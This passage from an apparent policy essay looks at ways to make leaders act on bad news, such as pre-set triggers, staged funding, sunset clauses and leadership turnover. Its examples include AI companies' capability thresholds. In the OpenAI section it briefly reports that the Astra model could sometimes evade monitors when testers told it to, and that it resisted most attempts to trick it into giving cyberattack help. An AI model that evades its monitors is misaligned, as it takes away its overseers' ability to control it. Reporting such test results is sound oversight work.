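The air-monitor study does not answer this objection, because China's leaders had declared a war on pollution and wanted accurate readings. The 35% jump shows how much officials can hide from leaders who want the truth, but it is not evidence that leaders who preferred not to know would have installed the monitors or would leave them running.

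Accurate information can still be useful to people other than the leader. Chinese city residents had little say over air policy, but once pollution readings became more accurate, they could look for masks and filters. In a democracy, legislators and voters can also use the information to overrule the leader, as Congress did with the supersonic transport after outside scientists publicly explained the aircraft's faults.

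Publishing findings is at least as important as having access to the leader. When CAISI stopped publishing its research, the White House could still ask CAISI's staff what they had found, but Congress and the public lost a source. A law could require CAISI to publish its results, leaving out technical details that would help attackers. A president who disliked the results could still leave CAISI's top job empty, but would find it harder to keep the results secret.

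## Ways to make leaders act on bad news

A leader with accurate figures on a failing programme may still gain by continuing it. To change that, a government can decide in advance how it will respond to bad results, let the programme's funding or legal authority expire, or bring in someone who has no past decision to defend. Another body can also overrule the leader, or someone can offer the leader a way to change course without embarrassment.

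### Triggers fixed in advance

A leader who agrees to a trigger accepts a consequence before knowing whether it will apply. AI developers call their version an if-then commitment. As Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, the developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on this rule, because those who think the danger is far off expect it to require little more than testing. Companies can adopt such rules voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them.

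In laboratory experiments, setting minimum targets helped people abandon a failing course of action, but a government can waive its own targets, as the United States can with its weapons programmes. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which dates from the early 1980s, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a weapon's unit cost rises far above plan. After the largest increases, the programme may continue only if the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do.

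In October 2008 the Pentagon declined to certify an army reconnaissance helicopter and cancelled it. In July 2024 it certified Sentinel, a new land-based nuclear missile, although the estimated cost had risen 81% to about $141 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 74 breaches of the law's cost limits in 47 programmes between 1997 and early 2011, so some programmes must have breached a limit, continued and breached another. The law mainly requires a senior official to sign a justification by a deadline. That is reasonable for a cost limit, because a project can go far over budget and still be worth finishing.

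### What AI companies did at their own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reached it, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this threshold. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

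The trigger changed how OpenAI acted. The company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing as the work it covers. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's two-week pause in training followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, so a visible accident may have influenced the company at least as much as the threshold did.

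OpenAI also wrote the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. Its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees them. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. So outsiders can't tell whether 27 days was enough time to make the model safe or whether the standard was too low.

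Meanwhile the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rules that old probably needed revising. But when a company rewrites a trigger just as a model reaches it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is improving the rule or avoiding it.

Anthropic's record is longer and more mixed. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, after building better filters to comply with its own policy. Later thresholds were harder to apply. In February 2026 the company had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Most of the relevant tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly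 on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after deciding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It explained that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, and that some studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the company dropped its commitment to pause and replaced the entry-level threshold with a more demanding one. They prefer this to a promise that the company would not have kept. They add that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could do the company serious harm, which gave it a reason not to declare it.

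On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the new threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models", according to the company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

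Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires security projects, full logging of AI development and externally reviewed risk reports once this threshold is met, but not a halt. Anthropic may have found it easier to make the declaration because the consequences were milder. If so, anyone designing a trigger faces a trade-off, because people are less likely to report reaching it if the consequences for them are more severe.

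The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless, but wants them to honour it anyway. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI depends on a "generational" improvement happening five times faster than in 2024 for "several months", but OpenAI defines neither term. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* suggests leaving the judgement to an independent body instead of the company, and halting when that body finds that models can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months.

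Even with independent measurement, companies would still face competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's old policy had a similar clause. A national law could apply one rule to every domestic company, but those companies could still cite foreign rivals as a reason to relax it.

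China's new five-year plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", but regulators do not announce the triggers beforehand. In the DigiChina forum on the plan, Angela Huyue Zhang explains that they let companies go ahead and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. The warnings that Sheng and colleagues proposed for underused computing centres would be triggers set in advance, and Beijing could impose them on provinces. But no court or legislature could make the leadership respect a trigger that applied to Beijing's own targets.

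### Money released in stages

Staged funding makes stopping the default, because a programme ends unless someone approves the next payment. Suppose a computing network will cost 100 billion, has a 60% chance of success and would be worth 120 billion. Committing all the money at once gives an expected loss of 28 billion. If a first stage costing 10 billion would reveal whether the network will work, the government can spend the other 90 billion only if the answer is yes. The expected result is then a gain:

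0.6 × (120 − 90) − 10 = 8 billion

This gain depends on the government stopping when the answer is no. Each failure it funds anyway costs another 90 billion. If it continued with more than 22% of the failures, the staged programme would lose money on average too.

Private investors routinely release money in stages. Paul Gompers's *Optimal Investment, Staging, and the Monitoring of Venture Capital* (1995) studied 794 companies and found that venture capitalists used shorter stages when a business did more research and had fewer physical assets. Governments can also stage funding. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) examined small research grants from the US Department of Energy. First-stage grants of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, while second-stage grants of about $1 million had no clear effect on it. By that measure, the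 department could apparently have withheld much of the larger sum with little loss.

Legislatures in democracies already approve money every year, but an annual vote is a weak test if it comes with no new evidence. Congress funded the supersonic transport for most of a decade. The most important vote should come before full-scale construction, while the programme still has few defenders. In a centralised system, the finance ministry can withhold payments to provinces, but it is unlikely to refuse money for a project the leader has personally endorsed.

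### Laws and programmes that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Thirty-six American states adopted such laws for their agencies from 1976 onward. In 1982 the campaign group Common Cause reported on about 1,500 reviews. Legislatures had closed nearly one in five agencies, modified almost a third, and renewed fewer than half with little or no change. The reviews therefore often led to changes, though many of the closed agencies were small boards with few defenders. Reviews also took so much time that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990.

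Large national programmes usually survive their expiry dates. In the 2024 budget year, the US government spent about $516 billion on activities whose legal authorisations had expired, according to the Congressional Budget Office. These included veterans' health care, whose authorisation had lapsed in 1998. Congress continues to fund such programmes almost automatically, and most of them are probably worth keeping.

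A deadline is most useful when new evidence has already arrived. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave intelligence agencies new surveillance powers, some of which were to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of those permanent in 2006 but kept renewing another, which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and when the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended bulk collection. The earlier deadlines had changed little because most people did not know about the bulk collection, but the 2015 deadline prevented supporters from waiting for the scandal to fade.

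A review clause is weaker, because the policy continues even if nobody acts on the review. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to amend the lists of high-risk and banned uses, but the lists stay in force either way.

Each of China's five-year plans has a fixed term, and the government evaluates it halfway through. In December 2023 the planning agency told the national legislature that cuts in energy use and carbon emissions per unit of GDP were behind schedule. The evaluation can therefore make bad news about numerical targets public. But the legislature can't use it to replace the leadership's goals, and the next plan can renew a failing policy without a contested vote. In China as in democracies, a fixed term allows a leader to let a programme lapse without declaring it a failure, as Japan did with the Fifth Generation project.

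### How often to review an AI policy

If computing capacity doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/9) over *m* months.

| Time between reviews | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.6-fold |
| 1 year | 2.5-fold |
| 2½ years | 10-fold |
| 5 years | about 100-fold |

The nine-month figure agrees with the latest estimate from the research group Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). The estimate covers the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, not of all chips in use. It does not measure how capable AI models are, so a hundredfold increase in computing does not make a policy a hundred times more wrong. But rules based on a fixed amount of computing quickly become obsolete. For example, if China's capacity doubled every nine months from June 2026, it would pass the country's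 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops in early 2028, before the plan was half over.

Delays within the review make this worse. If officials use data from the start of the year, hold the review at the end and take six months to act, capacity will have quadrupled by the time they act. Reviewing more often also has a drawback, because rushed reviews are worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid hurried work (Anthropic, 2026).

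One solution is to review a strategy each time capacity doubles instead of on fixed dates. Reviews would then happen more often if growth sped up and less often if it slowed. Capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, doubling in less than five months, but growth has since slowed considerably. Parts of a strategy that change slowly, such as school curricula or power lines, don't need reviews this often.

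### Giving the decision to someone new

In the laboratory, Dunegan and colleagues found that handing a failing project to a newcomer helped only under some conditions when they studied engineering managers. Data on real leadership changes are more encouraging.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for bad loans and more write-offs. The original managers may have been reluctant to admit that they had lent to the wrong people. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off loans early, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors and make their own later results look better. The extra write-offs therefore don't show that new managers judge every loan correctly.

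In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016) found a similar pattern in large American companies. Chief executives sell or close more of the business early on, then sell less and invest more the longer they stay. The quality of investment appears to fall as they gain control over their boards. In an earlier study, Weisbach found that companies were also more likely to sell off bad acquisitions after a chief executive's ordinary retirement, when it is less likely that the company changed leaders because it already wanted to sell failing divisions.

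Political scientist Sarah Croco's *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) offers the closest evidence on national leaders. Croco counted leaders as responsible for a war if they were in power when it began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a responsible predecessor. Responsible leaders were more likely to end their wars on favourable terms, which is consistent with their having more reason to hold out for a good result. Domestic audiences also punished them for losing, but spared leaders who were not responsible. Holding out was not necessarily a mistake, since some responsible leaders got better terms. But the results suggest that replacing a leader is not enough to remove the incentive to hold out if the successor is politically connected to the old one. By Croco's definition, a successor from Trump's own administration would share responsibility for his AI strategy,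 while a president from the other party would not.

### When the same leader stays

China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and the more powerful post of party leader has no fixed limit. Even without scheduled turnover at the top, the leadership can help correct local mistakes by rotating lower officials. A new provincial governor can close an idle computing park that a predecessor built, and a ministry can assign a review to officials who did not design the programme. But the new governor may still prefer not to close the park, because that would mean admitting the loss and finding money for the creditors.

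Rotating officials helps much less if the top leader chose the goal, because the new officials report to the same person. The most reliable form of turnover is then the leader's death, which no government can schedule. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors decided to seek an end to the Korean War, and the two sides signed an armistice that July. The United States also had a new president, so Stalin's death can't explain the whole change.

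A leader who stays in office could still hand one decision to a rival faction or an expert commission and promise to accept the result. That promise would be easiest to break when the result was unwelcome, but the leader would have to keep it even then.

### Bodies that can overrule the executive

Congress stopped the supersonic transport programme when the president would not. After the 2026 midterms, a different party will be able to investigate Trump's AI policy. Courts can also end a programme, but only if a suitable case reaches them.

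Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to claim that welfare recipients owed money. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law, but the government introduced it without one. From 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, which avoided a binding judgment, and it kept using the method on other people. It stopped in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. An elected government continued the scheme for more than two years after independent rulings against it because the tribunal could cancel only individual debts.

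Bodies with the power to overrule leaders can also be wrong, as Congress was when it protected the Clinch River reactor. Adding more of these bodies makes it harder to start a bad policy but also harder to end one. In a centralised system, by definition, no body can overrule the leadership.

### Changing course without admitting fault

Voters are more forgiving of a leader who cites new information when changing course. Governments can also design procedures that give leaders an excuse to do so. The clearest success is the process the United States adopted for closing military bases. Between 1977 and 1988, the Pentagon could close hardly any large bases because members of Congress defended the ones in their districts. From 1988, an independent commission drew up a single list of closures, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could publicly oppose closing their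 local base but could not save it. The government closed more than 350 installations over five rounds.

A similar commission could recommend which publicly funded computing centres to close. Putting all the proposed closures on one list would keep regions from trading votes to save their own centres. But the method works only when leaders agree that something has to close. In the case of military bases, leaders agreed that the country had too many, and they could close some without conceding that having an army was a mistake.

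China's leaders need such a procedure less, because they can blame local officials, as they did over data centres, or declare victory, as they did over zero-COVID.

### What easy reversal costs

If a government can easily change its mind, companies may not invest in what it wants. Suppose a supplier must spend 10 billion on a chip factory that would earn 4 billion a year for four years, as long as the government's programme continues. If the programme has a 20% chance of cancellation before each year's payment, the expected earnings are about 9.4 billion, less than the factory costs, so the supplier won't build it.

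A sunset clause can disrupt an industry without ending the policy, as the American tax credit for wind farms shows. Congress repeatedly let the credit lapse or come close to expiring. Developers rushed to finish projects before the end of 2012, adding about 13 gigawatts that year and only about one in 2013, partly because they had brought work forward. Congress renewed the credit anyway. Frequent renewals also attract lobbyists. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks let politicians repeatedly collect contributions from the same beneficiaries.

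People usually reply that investors fear arbitrary changes more than predictable ones, so a government should announce in advance when it will change course. If it guarantees the supplier's first two years and can cancel only after that, expected earnings rise to almost 14 billion, and the factory is worth building. But the government then can't stop for two years, during which computing capacity would grow about sixfold.

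Germany set a similar rule for solar power. Subsidies for new installations would fall faster if people installed more panels than planned, while owners of existing panels would keep their original rate. Investors could therefore calculate their returns before building. But panel prices fell much faster than officials had expected, and the government had to make extra cuts in 2010 and 2012. Rules like this depend on accurate forecasts, and forecasts for AI are likely to be less accurate than those for solar.

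Spain's experience was worse. In 2007 the government announced that it would set a deadline for claiming its solar subsidy once installations approached a target of about 400 megawatts. Developers hurried to meet the deadline and added more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008. The government later cut payments even to existing plants, and investors took it to international arbitration. If Beijing announced that it would stop approving computing centres once capacity reached a certain level, provinces might also race to build.

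Announcing conditions in advance also makes companies lobby earlier. A company that can't argue about whether to cut its subsidy will argue about how to define "utilisation" or who should measure it. This is probably still an improvement, because companies argue about the definition before anyone knows exactly who will benefit.

The reply fails most clearly when nobody can hold the government to its conditions. A supplier in a democratic system can sue over a broken contract, but in a centralised system it has to trust that the leadership will neither cancel early nor keep funding a rival that has failed its review. The reply also fails in a race, because if a government publishes its condition for slowing down, a foreign rival knows how long it has to hold out.
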